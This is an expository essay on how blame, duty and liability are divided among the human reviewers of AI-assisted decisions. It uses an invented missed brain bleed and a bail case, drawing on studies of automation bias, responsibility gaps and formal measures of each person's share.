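# Shared responsibility among human reviewers of AI-assisted decisions in hospitals and courts

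## Who reviews an AI-assisted decision in a hospital and in a court

Hospitals and courts use AI decision-support tools to help people decide such things as whether a scan shows a bleed or whether a defendant should await trial in jail. The tool rarely decides alone. It produces a score, a warning or a draft, and several people then read that output, or a colleague's judgment based on it, before anyone acts. A reviewer is anyone who sees the tool's output, directly or at second hand, and can influence the decision. Remote reviewers work from data sent to them and never meet the patient or the party in person. How responsibility for a harmful decision is divided among reviewers is a question in moral philosophy, psychology and law. Two invented cases, each based on existing arrangements, illustrate it.

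### A head scan read at night

A 70-year-old man who takes blood thinners falls at home and reaches a small hospital at one in the morning. An AI tool checks his head computed tomography (CT) scan for bleeding and flags none. A radiologist in another city, working for a remote reading company, sends a preliminary report of no bleeding. The emergency physician discharges the man at three. At eight, the hospital's staff radiologist opens the scan and finds a thin layer of blood on the surface of the brain. By the time anyone reaches the man by phone, he is confused and cannot lift his left arm.

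| Reviewer | What they see | What they may change | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote radiologist | The scan, any flag, a short written request; no earlier scans | The preliminary report | Minutes | Preliminary report |
| Emergency physician | The patient, the blood tests, the preliminary report; usually not the tool's output | Treatment, admission, discharge; can ask for another reading | An hour or two | Clinical notes, discharge letter |
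| Staff radiologist | The scan, earlier scans, the hospital file, the preliminary report | The final report | The next morning, among the night's other scans | Final report, with a note of any discrepancy |

The university hospital in Greifswald, Germany, uses the human part of this chain. At night and on weekends, its on-call radiologists read CT scans for the hospital and eight smaller ones, and a senior radiologist checks their reports on the next regular day shift. For the smaller hospitals, the on-call radiologists can talk to the referring physician and the scanner technician but can't open earlier scans, because the hospitals share no archive. In *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) expected more errors in remote reports, but the senior radiologist's check led to clinically important changes at similar rates, in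 98 of 1,700 remote reports (5.8%) and 335 of 5,509 in-house reports (6.1%). The same 20 radiologists wrote both kinds, so the comparison is a reasonable test of the effect of distance. It is a poorer test of accuracy, because the senior radiologist's opinion was the only standard and data protection rules kept the researchers from following up the patients.

Other companies and agencies use an AI tool at the start of the process. Medica, a British teleradiology company, has used one called qER on urgent head scans since the end of 2020. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool missed 16 of 112 bleeds in a sample of 1,315 of those scans from 44 hospitals. The auditing radiologists rated none of the 16 as significant. The authors all work for Medica or for qER's maker, and the auditors saw the tool's answer before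 giving their own, so the result may make the tool look better than it is.

"Minutes" in the table is literal. Before the US veterans' national teleradiology program adopted an AI tool, its radiologists spent a median of 6 minutes 48 seconds on an unremarkable head scan, according to *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024). Scans also wait before anyone opens them, and an AI flag may do little to shorten that wait in an emergency department. At the academic medical center in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, the median wait for emergency scans was 14 minutes with a flag and 16 without.

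Records matter here because the physician acts on the first report, which the second then supersedes. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* advises radiologists to archive the preliminary report separately, with the time and the name of whoever received it. It also advises them to tell the treating physician about a significant change as soon as possible and to note that conversation in the final report. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) asks for much the same in *Interpretation of Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, including permanent, time-stamped copies. Not every hospital's system keeps such copies. Storjohann and colleagues had to drop 255 reports because edits made in unclear circumstances had overwritten the original findings. In a case like the man's, nobody would then be able to show what the emergency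 physician had read at three in the morning.

### A bail decision by video link

Police arrest a 24-year-old man for burglary. A pretrial officer, who gathers information for the court before the first hearing, enters his age, charge and record into a risk-assessment tool. A state database lists two missed court dates, and the officer enters both. The database does not show that the man missed one of them because he was in another county's jail. The tool returns a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk that he will fail to appear, and recommends detention. The officer's supervisor may override the recommendation but lets it stand. A judge on a video link hears the prosecutor and the defense lawyer and orders the man held. Nine days later a second judge, who has the jail record, releases him, but by then he has lost his job.

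| Reviewer | What they see | What they may change | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial officer | The defendant, the databases, the tool's questions and result | The entries and the accompanying report | Hours | Completed form and report |
| Supervisor | The form, the score, the recommendation | The recommendation | Minutes | Written reasons for an override; often nothing if they agree |
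| First judge | The report, both sides' arguments, the defendant on a screen | Release, its conditions, or detention | Minutes in the hearing | Order with reasons, recording of the hearing |
| Second judge | The order, the record of the hearing, new evidence | May confirm, amend or revoke the order | Days | Second order |

The supervisor's row differs from the others because supervisors document an override but may leave no record when they agree. A later reader therefore cannot tell whether a supervisor who agreed had checked the database or only clicked through.

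US federal law includes most of these roles. Under section 3154 of Title 18 of the United States Code, pretrial services officers collect and verify information about the defendant and may recommend release or detention. Section 3142 gives the defendant a lawyer and the right to testify and question witnesses at a detention hearing. It also requires a judge who orders detention to give written findings and reasons. Section 3145 allows the parties to ask the trial court to review a magistrate judge's order. Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure permits a first appearance by video if the defendant consents.

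In New Jersey, for example, judges receive the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant, ordinarily within 48 hours of the defendant's committal to jail. The assessment adds up points for nine facts about a person's age, charge and record. It gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a separate flag for a possible violent arrest. A clerk could do the sum by hand, and many people would hesitate to call the tool AI. That hardly affects the division of responsibility, since officers and judges must decide how far to rely on the scores either way.

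### Kinds of remote review

The remote radiologist cannot see the patient or the earlier scans, and gives advice that someone at the bedside can reject. The judge on video is also remote, but can still question the defendant and hear the reply, and makes the decision. The second judge may work mainly from documents.

In remote intensive care, doctors and nurses in a control room watch many patients at once through cameras and monitor feeds, and call or instruct the bedside staff when something changes. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta has stationed some of its staff in Australia so that they can cover the American night during their own day. The local physicians decide how much authority to give the remote team, and that authority can differ between patients the team is watching at the same time. *Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients With Mortality, Complications,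 and Length of Stay* (Thomas, Lucke and colleagues, 2009) examines one American program in which local physicians gave the remote team full authority over treatment for roughly a third of patients. For the rest, the team could step in only when the patient's life was in danger.

### Scores, flags and drafts

In qER, a neural network trained on head scans gives each new scan a score between 0 and 1 for the probability of a bleed. If the score is above a threshold, the software puts a flag beside the scan in the radiologist's worklist. If the threshold were 0.5, scans scoring 0.48 and 0.02 would look identical to the radiologist because neither would be flagged. Even the auditors in the study by Pettet and colleagues had no access to the scores.

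Regulators limit the information some AI flags may give clinicians. The US rule on radiological triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080, covers devices that notify clinicians of an urgent scan. These devices do not mark a location in the image or remove a scan from the queue, and ordinary reading remains the default for every case. The FDA's *Product Classification* likewise excludes any information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. Medica's radiologists, by contrast, also get an additional image with an overlay around the suspected bleed.

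The absence of a flag is harder to interpret than its presence. In the veterans' program, the tool caught 75.6% of the bleeds that radiologists reported, and only 21.1% of its flags were correct. It also returned an error instead of a result on 5.48% of scans, according to the study's data card, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*. The researchers treated the radiologist's report as the truth, so a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed, like the one in the man who fell, would have counted as a correct all-clear.

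Some AI tools draft text that a person then edits and signs. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a model that drafted X-ray reports across a 12-hospital system in a median of three seconds. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds per study, and peers who rated the finished reports without knowing which had used a draft found no difference in accuracy. In the median chest report, radiologists made 31 changes for every 100 drafted words. The hospital system logged both the draft and the final version. Without such a log, no one can tell from a signed report which sentences the radiologist wrote and which they left unchanged. The FDA has cleared a tool that reads breast ultrasound images and writes a report, according to Healthcare Dive, with the final assessment left to the radiologist. Courts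 have also begun to encounter AI-generated draft orders.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system failed to detect it, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong instruction from the system. The hospital case resembles an omission error, and the bail case resembles a commission error.

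A single case can illustrate the problem but can't show that the tool caused the error. The remote radiologist might have missed such a thin bleed without the tool, and only a comparison with unaided readers can separate the tool's influence from ordinary error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports such a comparison for prescribing. Correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag an error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it.

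The night reading is a particular concern. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says the effect is reportedly strongest when the system indicates that a case is normal. It also says people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. At Medica, 98.6% of unflagged scans had no bleed. A radiologist who read these scans less carefully would still be right nearly every time, which would reinforce the habit.

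It is less certain how strong automation bias is among professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the three positive studies that did the same found much weaker effects. Online workers are a poor stand-in for judges deciding real cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds evidence of the bias in medical diagnosis, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

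### Five senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least five things, and a person can be responsible in one sense without being so in another.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The pretrial officer has it, because the wrong entry raised the score. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, and it requires more. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name three conditions that together suffice for it: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over one's own actions. An officer who copied the database faithfully, with no sign that anything was missing, fails the second condition. The entry caused harm and the officer may deserve no blame for it. (For oversight to be effective, the authors add a fourth condition, fitting intentions: the person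 must also want to reduce the risk.)

The duties of a role exist before anything goes wrong. The staff radiologist had no part in the discharge, yet once he sees the blood he has a duty to notify the treating physician. The emergency physician has duties regarding the report too. The American College of Radiology holds that whoever orders a scan shares responsibility for obtaining the result and acting on it, though the College states that the document setting out this position does not set a legal standard of care.

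Accountability means having to explain oneself to someone, such as a patient, an employer, a professional body or a higher court. Often a senior person is held accountable. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) points out that every patient admitted to hospital in the British National Health Service has a named responsible consultant, while the other professionals keep some liability appropriate to their role. If the man who fell had been an inpatient in such a hospital, a consultant asleep at home might have had to account for a reading she never saw and could not have changed.

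Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay or impose another sanction. It does not always coincide with blame. A hospital can owe damages for an employee's negligence even if the hospital itself was not at fault. A judge who jails a man after barely glancing at the file may deserve blame but still be immune from a suit for damages. The remote radiologist could turn out to be responsible in all five senses, while most of the others are responsible in only some. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed.

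## Moral responsibility when many people contribute

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government decisions to which many officials contribute. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had acted voluntarily, and then to examine each excuse. He disliked the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole organization.

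Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams and companies write most software, so one person rarely causes a failure alone. She added that people often blame the computer, which makes it easier for everyone else to avoid answering for the harm. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) calls AI "an exacerbated case" of the problem because so many people influence a system's behavior and its effects. Hospitals and courts add reviewers to the many people who built the tool.

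### Testing each reviewer of the head scan

A person usually deserves blame for a harm only if they contributed to it, had control over what they did, knew enough and did something wrong. Porter and colleagues turn these conditions into tests, using the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for causation. Under this test, someone is a cause of an outcome if their conduct was part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce it, and the set would not have been enough without that conduct. An outcome can have many causes, and a cause need not be the main one.

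For Porter and colleagues, a person has control if they could in practice have chosen not to be a cause, and knowledge if they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If someone was a cause and had both control and knowledge, it is fair to ask for their reasons. Blame also requires that they fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect people generally expect.

In the case of the man who fell, the remote radiologist helped cause his discharge. The thin bleed, the report of no bleeding and the physician's trust in that report were together enough to produce it, but would not have been enough without the report. The radiologist also had control, since nobody else decided what the report said. The radiologist did not know about the blood, but ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. Careful radiologists miss some thin bleeds, so there may have been no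 wrongdoing if this one read the scan as closely as usual. Skimming the scan because the tool had raised no flag would have been wrong.

The emergency physician caused the discharge and could have kept the man until morning or asked for another reading. She knew that he took blood thinners and may have known that preliminary reports are sometimes wrong, but she usually could not see the tool's output. Whether she did wrong depends on whether a careful physician would have kept such a patient in the hospital despite a clear report.

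The staff radiologist had no part in the discharge, which happened five hours before he opened the scan. He may have contributed to the delay in reaching the patient after eight, but if he called as soon as he saw the blood, he did nothing that needs an excuse.

The missing flag is the least certain cause. It matters only if it changed how the remote radiologist read the scan, and nobody can establish that from one case. Even if it did, Porter and colleagues would not hold the tool morally responsible, because software cannot choose to act otherwise.

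All three reviewers may therefore have a good excuse, even though the man was seriously harmed. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this situation.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no one meets the conditions of responsibility. The term comes from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce his argument to two premises. The first is that systems that learn and adjust themselves are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control or predict. The second is that a person can be morally responsible for what a system does only if people can sufficiently control and predict it. Together they imply that no one is responsible for what some of these systems do.

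Lang and colleagues apply the argument to medical AI whose workings are opaque even to its programmers. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumor is malignant. An AI tool with a better record than his rates it benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the tool before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumor is malignant and the patient dies. Without the tool, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgment.

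Clinicians ordinarily have a duty to anticipate errors, explain a diagnosis, answer for harm and prevent the same mistake from happening again. An opaque tool may make each of these impossible, because no one can say for which patients it will err or why it erred in a particular case. Lang and colleagues argue that if people can have a duty only when they can fulfill it, these duties may no longer belong to anyone.

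Some critics say there is no responsibility gap because nobody has done wrong if the tool met an accepted standard. On this view, a tool that misdiagnoses 2.5% of cancers is like a factory that ships a tolerated share of defective parts. Other critics deny the gap by tracing the harm back to a person. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, for instance, holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. Lang and colleagues reply to the first group that an accepted standard may not be morally adequate, which is the point in dispute. They reply to the second that causing a harm is not enough for moral responsibility, and that in practice many people cause it together.

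The case for a responsibility gap is weaker with the head scan than with the tumor. In the tumor example, the radiologist had good reason to think the tool was better than he was. The remote radiologist had much less reason to think so, given how many bleeds the tool in the veterans' program missed. The scan was also available to read whether or not the tool flagged it. A careful radiologist working without software could have missed the same bleed, and few people would call that a new kind of responsibility gap.

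### Too many candidates for blame

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) argue that responsibility is hard to assign when too many people could be held responsible. They call this a diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists use the same phrase for the weaker sense of duty people have when others share a task, but Bleher and Braun mainly mean that several people could reasonably be blamed and there is no settled way to choose among them.

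Their example is a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer. On an ordinary tumor board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons review a patient's data together and agree on a treatment. The digital version adds a neural network trained on decisions that physicians made for earlier patients. For a new patient, the network works through these steps:

1. It compares the patient's data with the earlier cases and with the features of each treatment: radiation, surgery or systemic therapy, which acts on the whole body.
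2. It calculates how probable each treatment decision is and turns the probabilities into recommendation scores.
3. It lists similar past cases so that the physicians can compare them.

A high score therefore means that earlier physicians would probably have chosen the treatment. It does not show that they would have been right.

Suppose the network recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy for a patient whose health makes surgery risky. The physician follows the recommendation, and the patient suffers serious harm. The error could lie in the training data, the learning process or the way the physician used the system, and even the developers may struggle to find it. The physician is an obvious person to blame, though she may have disagreed with the recommendation and followed it only because the system had always been right before. The developers, the company that supplied the system and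 the hospital could also be blamed. In Germany, the attending physician, the medical director and the hospital may all be legally responsible for the same outcome, depending on their contracts.

Bleher and Braun also consider a case in which the software runs correctly and the physicians interpret its output sensibly, but the old treatment decisions were biased against a group of patients. The physicians who made those decisions influenced a new patient's treatment without ever seeing her.

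On this view, a responsibility gap arises when people manage diffusion badly. Those who could be held responsible wait for one another, or the facts become so obscure that the patient cannot press a claim against anyone. Bleher and Braun propose three precautions. Designers should build in ways to monitor and control the system. Patients and clinicians should help design it and decide who answers for what. Hospitals should have procedures for handling errors, including a place for patients to complain, a chance for reconciliation and perhaps a common compensation fund.

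These precautions would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but Bleher and Braun acknowledge that their account cannot determine how to distribute responsibility. The account also fits a tumor board better than a night reading, because the members of a board can agree in one meeting who will check the network's recommendation. The remote radiologist, the emergency physician and the staff radiologist work one after another, for two employers, and may never speak to each other. Someone would have to assign that check for them before the night begins.

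### Blame for the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish thinks people often find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

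Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber faced no criminal charge, despite well-documented engineering failures. The driver was partly at fault, so the injustice lay in how much of the blame she carried alone. (Legal writers have a related worry that clinicians will become "liability sinks".)

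When makers of medical software describe the clinician as the one who decides, the clinician can appear solely responsible if a recommendation harms a patient. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) cites an IBM consultant who said that the company's Watson system only made recommendations to doctors.

A senior clinician collects advice from many people, looks for mistakes in it and answers for the decision. This may seem to justify holding her responsible when some of the advice comes from an AI system, but Smith and colleagues reply that the arrangement works only if she can find the mistakes. She cannot question an opaque system's reasoning as she could a colleague's. Hospitals use the system precisely because it can do things she cannot, yet they expect her to know when it is wrong, so she is at fault whether she follows bad advice or rejects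 good advice.

Smith and colleagues argue that the developer also meets the ordinary conditions of responsibility. Nobody forces a company to sell medical software, and it can foresee that the software will sometimes be wrong and that busy clinicians will sometimes miss the errors. Their example is a system that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, but they survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The system was never put into use, but a clinician who trusted it might have sent a patient with asthma home. They would hold both the clinician and the developer responsible, the clinician because she should have known that asthma made the case more dangerous.

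Their reply protects the emergency physician less than it protects the physician on the digital tumor board. Her advice came from a human radiologist, and she could have telephoned to ask how certain the radiologist was. It is also unclear who the nearest human is, because the remote radiologist was nearest to the tool and the emergency physician was nearest to the patient. She signed the discharge and is the only one the patient met, so he may well blame her first.

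Elish's claim about who gets blamed and Matthias's claim about who deserves blame can both be true of the same case, because people may look hardest for someone to blame when nobody clearly deserves blame.

### Duties of each role

Hospitals and courts could settle each reviewer's duties in advance and judge the reviewer only by those duties. The remote radiologist would have to read the whole scan, flagged or not, and the emergency physician would have to weigh the report against the patient's condition. In the bail case, the pretrial officer might have a duty to ask the defendant about any missed court date before entering it. The defendant could then have said that he had been in another county's jail.

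Such duties can be unfair, however. A hospital could create a moral crumple zone by formally requiring the remote radiologist to catch every error the tool makes. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria to prevent this. A duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. A duty to reread every unflagged scan might fail the last two if the radiologist also had to clear a long queue. If it did, whoever assigned it would be answerable for doing so.

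Under the criteria, no one is to blame if the duties were reasonable and everyone performed them, for example if the radiologist read carefully, the physician examined the man properly and the staff radiologist called at once. That may be the right answer, but the man might still reasonably expect an explanation and some help.

### The institution as a group

The hospital and the reading company, not the three reviewers, decided that the remote radiologist would work without the earlier scans and that the second reading could wait until morning. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as moral agents, which they describe as the prevailing view among philosophers. Smith and colleagues propose much the same for software companies, because it would be nearly impossible to work out which employee contributed which part of a faulty recommendation.

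One objection to blaming a hospital itself is that it acts only through people. If all of them have good excuses, it is hard to see what remains to blame, and if some do not, blaming the hospital may protect them. Porter and colleagues are particularly open to this objection because they think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members.

An example adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit suggests a reply. A committee of three will buy an AI tool only if the tool is accurate enough and the night staff can cope with its flags. Ana thinks both conditions are met, Ben accepts only the first, and Carla accepts only the second. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the committee votes on them separately, it buys the tool even though Ben and Carla both think it should not.

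Ben and Carla can each truthfully say that they opposed the purchase, and Ana can say that she was outnumbered. The hospital still made the decision, which is some reason to hold it responsible. That answer is incomplete, because someone also chose the voting rule. In the case of the head scan, no single institution includes everyone involved, since the remote radiologist works for a different company.

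### Shared responsibility without fault

People sometimes accept responsibility for things that were not their fault. Bleher and Braun point out that owners answer for damage their pets cause, even damage the owners could not have foreseen. Lang and colleagues want everyone involved in opaque medical AI to similarly share responsibility that no one strictly deserves. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the decision to the patient and answer for the harm. Programmers and their companies would try to anticipate errors and correct them.

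In Lang and colleagues' tumor example, the radiologist would tell the patient that he had relied on a tool that was rarely wrong, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry to have failed in his responsibility. The hospital might help with the patient's losses, and the developer would use the error to improve the tool. Lang and colleagues argue that refusing to do these things would be wrong, though not blameworthy, because the companies and hospitals knew when they built and bought the tool that its errors would be hard to explain or attribute.

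This can seem unfair to the radiologist, who was arguably obliged to defer to the more accurate tool and must now bear a burden for having done so. Lang and colleagues accept that some situations leave people no comfortable option, and they say the burden is much smaller if everyone shares it.

That answer works only if the others share responsibility. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company may decline for commercial reasons while a conscientious physician apologizes, which would make her a moral crumple zone by her own choice. Lang and colleagues also consider the worry that an apology could invite a lawsuit. They reply that a more accurate tool should mean fewer errors overall, but that would do little to help a physician who is sued after apologizing for an error.

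### Separating the strands

Porter and colleagues take the statement "A is responsible for O" and ask who or what A is, what O is and which kind of responsibility is at issue, rather than looking for a single responsible party. A can be an AI system, a person or an institution, and O can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. The responsibility can be causal, moral or legal, or it can be the duties of a role. They suggest starting with the causes and duties, then checking whether each person or institution also meets the conditions for blame or liability. Their example is a fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. For the head scan, the method might give the following result.

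| Event | Who contributed | Whose role covers it | What blame depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool raises no flag | The tool, its maker | The maker | Whether the maker should have foreseen and reduced such misses |
| The report finds no bleeding | The remote radiologist, perhaps the missing flag | The remote radiologist | How closely the radiologist read the scan |
| The man goes home | The emergency physician, the remote radiologist | The emergency physician | Whether a careful physician would have kept him |
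| Nobody rereads the scan before eight | Managers who planned the staffing | The hospital | Whether an earlier check was feasible |
| Nobody reaches the man in time | Whoever was slow to call, if anyone was | The staff radiologist, the hospital | How soon they began calling |

The table makes it harder to blame the emergency physician for everything just because her name is on the discharge letter. It also includes the hospital's staffing decision, which is easy to overlook because nobody made it that night.

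The table does not show how much blame each party deserves. The remote radiologist appears in two rows but is not therefore twice as responsible as the maker. Porter and colleagues accept that the answers are often matters of degree, and offer a way to notice when one person carries too much responsibility. Measuring each person's share numerically requires a different method.

Their categories also leave out groups that are not institutions, such as teams, though they say these could be added later. If the three reviewers of the head scan form a group, it is one of this kind.

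### Why one account stops at a single overseer

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a philosophical account of human oversight that sets aside the problem of several reviewers. It concerns AI agents, which carry out many steps without asking permission for each one. In its example, the leader of a research group has an agent that handles her email. She tells the agent in advance what to pursue, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when to consult her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

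If an agent causes a harm that her role required her to guard against, she must answer for it by giving her reasons, even if she did nothing wrong. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This resembles the proposal by Lang and colleagues, except that her responsibility does not depend on her volunteering for it. It comes from her role and from her earlier opportunity to take precautions.

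Baum and colleagues limit the account to one person overseeing one or more systems. An oversight arrangement could include several people, they say, but the analysis of responsibility "resists straightforward extension" to them. They say little about why, though an earlier step in their argument suggests a reason. The considerations that should guide the agent are the leader's own because of her roles. She must protect confidential work as a member of her institution and make time for students as their supervisor. These roles identify her as the person who has to answer and provide the standard for judging her instructions.

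When reviewers have different roles, no single standard applies to their joint decisions. An emergency physician may want a tool to flag anything that could be blood, while a remote radiologist with a long queue may want fewer false alarms. If they set the tool's threshold together, they might choose a compromise that neither would have chosen alone. After a missed bleed, it would be unclear whether to judge the threshold by the physician's duties or the radiologist's.

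Baum and colleagues allow that an overseer and the company that provides the AI may each be fully answerable for the same harm. Responsibility is "not a pie", they write, so one party's share does not reduce the other's. But their tasks are separate, and each can answer for its own. The physician and the radiologist who set a threshold together, by contrast, would have to answer for the same decision, and each could say that the other had insisted on it.

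## Formal measures of each reviewer's share

Computer scientists and philosophers have devised ways to measure how much each member of a group contributed to an outcome and who could have prevented it. To use one, an analyst first describes who acts, in what order, and how many objections it takes to change the result. Most of the standard examples are elections, rescues and polluting factories, so applying the measures to hospitals and courts takes some care.

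### Degree of responsibility

On the simplest test, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when more people contribute than the outcome required. If 11 people elect a candidate by 11 votes to 0, removing any one vote would not change the result, so on this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), count a vote as a cause if it would have mattered had some of the other votes been different. Its degree of responsibility is

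1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this person's act becomes decisive. After an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and then any one of the remaining six could change the result. Each voter therefore has a degree of 1/6. After a 1001–0 vote it would be 1/501. In an actual 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, and the five losing voters have 0.

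These numbers do not add up to a fixed total. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election have a total of 6, while the eleven unanimous voters have 11/6. A degree of 1/2 means only that one other person would also have had to act differently to change the outcome, not that the reviewer owes half the damages. This fits the view of Baum and colleagues that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people.

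The formula is also somewhat arbitrary. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that in some settings the degree of responsibility should halve with each further change needed to make the act decisive. He cites experimental evidence that people assign responsibility roughly this way, and later work arguing that they also consider how many different changes would make the act decisive.

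A bigger difficulty is that the degree depends on the analyst's model of the case. Suppose that a correct entry about the missed court date would have changed the tool's recommendation in the bail case. The pretrial officer's entry then has a degree of 1 if the judge was going to follow the recommendation, and 0 if she would have held any burglary suspect with that record. Nobody can tell from one hearing which is true. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people can then argue openly about which model fits the facts. However, they can't use the calculation to settle that argument.

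### Blame and what a reviewer knew

Degree of responsibility does not depend on what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. For each situation a person considered possible before acting, they multiply the person's degree of responsibility by the situation's probability, then add up the results.

In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

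The definition of degree of blame leaves open which beliefs to use. For example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what he believed at the time, but high if it is based on what he would have believed had he read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. It could also be based on what he believes after the death. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these sets of beliefs as relevant.

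A reviewer's degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs are used to calculate it. In a hypothetical case, a radiologist is the first of three people to read a scan, any one of them can stop a wrong report, and the AI tool has raised no flag. At Medica, about 1.4% of unflagged scans contained a bleed. She takes this as the chance of a bleed and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that both later reviewers would miss it. If she clears the scan, her degree of blame for a missed bleed is 0.014 × 0.25, or 0.0035. If a careful look would have made her 80% sure of a bleed, her blame relative to what she should have believed is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. Once everyone knows that there was a bleed and that the other two missed it, the figure is 1.

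Under this calculation, the more she trusts her colleagues to catch her mistakes, the less blame she has for making them. If she thought they would both miss a bleed only once in a hundred times, her blame would fall from 0.2 to 0.008. Yet many people would blame her more for skimming a scan because someone else was going to check it. A hospital could instead use the confidence she ought to have had in her colleagues, but it would need to know how often they miss what she misses.

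### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

The NESS test, which Porter and colleagues use for causation, is another way to deal with surplus contributors. Legal scholars developed it for cases in which several people cause one harm. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates it with three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger. Any two could have lifted it, so no single walker was necessary for the rescue. But each was a necessary member of a pair that would have been sufficient, so all three count as causes under the test.

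Braham and van Hees base a numerical measure on the test. It is a version of the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power. "Normalized" means that the shares add up to 1, so each of the three walkers would have a third. They also point out that Chockler and Halpern's "degree of responsibility" measures causal contribution, despite its name.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees also hold that a person is morally responsible only if they had a reasonable alternative with a higher "avoidance potential". An option's avoidance potential is the number of realistic combinations of other people's choices in which taking that option would not make the person a cause of the outcome. If two snipers shoot a man at the same moment, each is responsible, even though the other's shot would have killed him anyway, because each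 could have held fire and so not been a cause. A driver who gives up his car to an armed robber is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, since nobody could reasonably expect him to risk his life.

A committee bought an AI tool although two of its three members, Ben and Carla, opposed the purchase. Ben thought the tool was accurate and voted accordingly, but he could have prevented the purchase by voting that it was inaccurate. Whether he is responsible depends on whether it would be reasonable to ask him to vote against his belief, and Braham and van Hees hesitate to ask that of people chosen as experts on the facts. A radiologist who sees no blood on a scan is in a similar position. She could avoid ever causing a missed bleed by reporting one on every scan, but most of those reports would be false.

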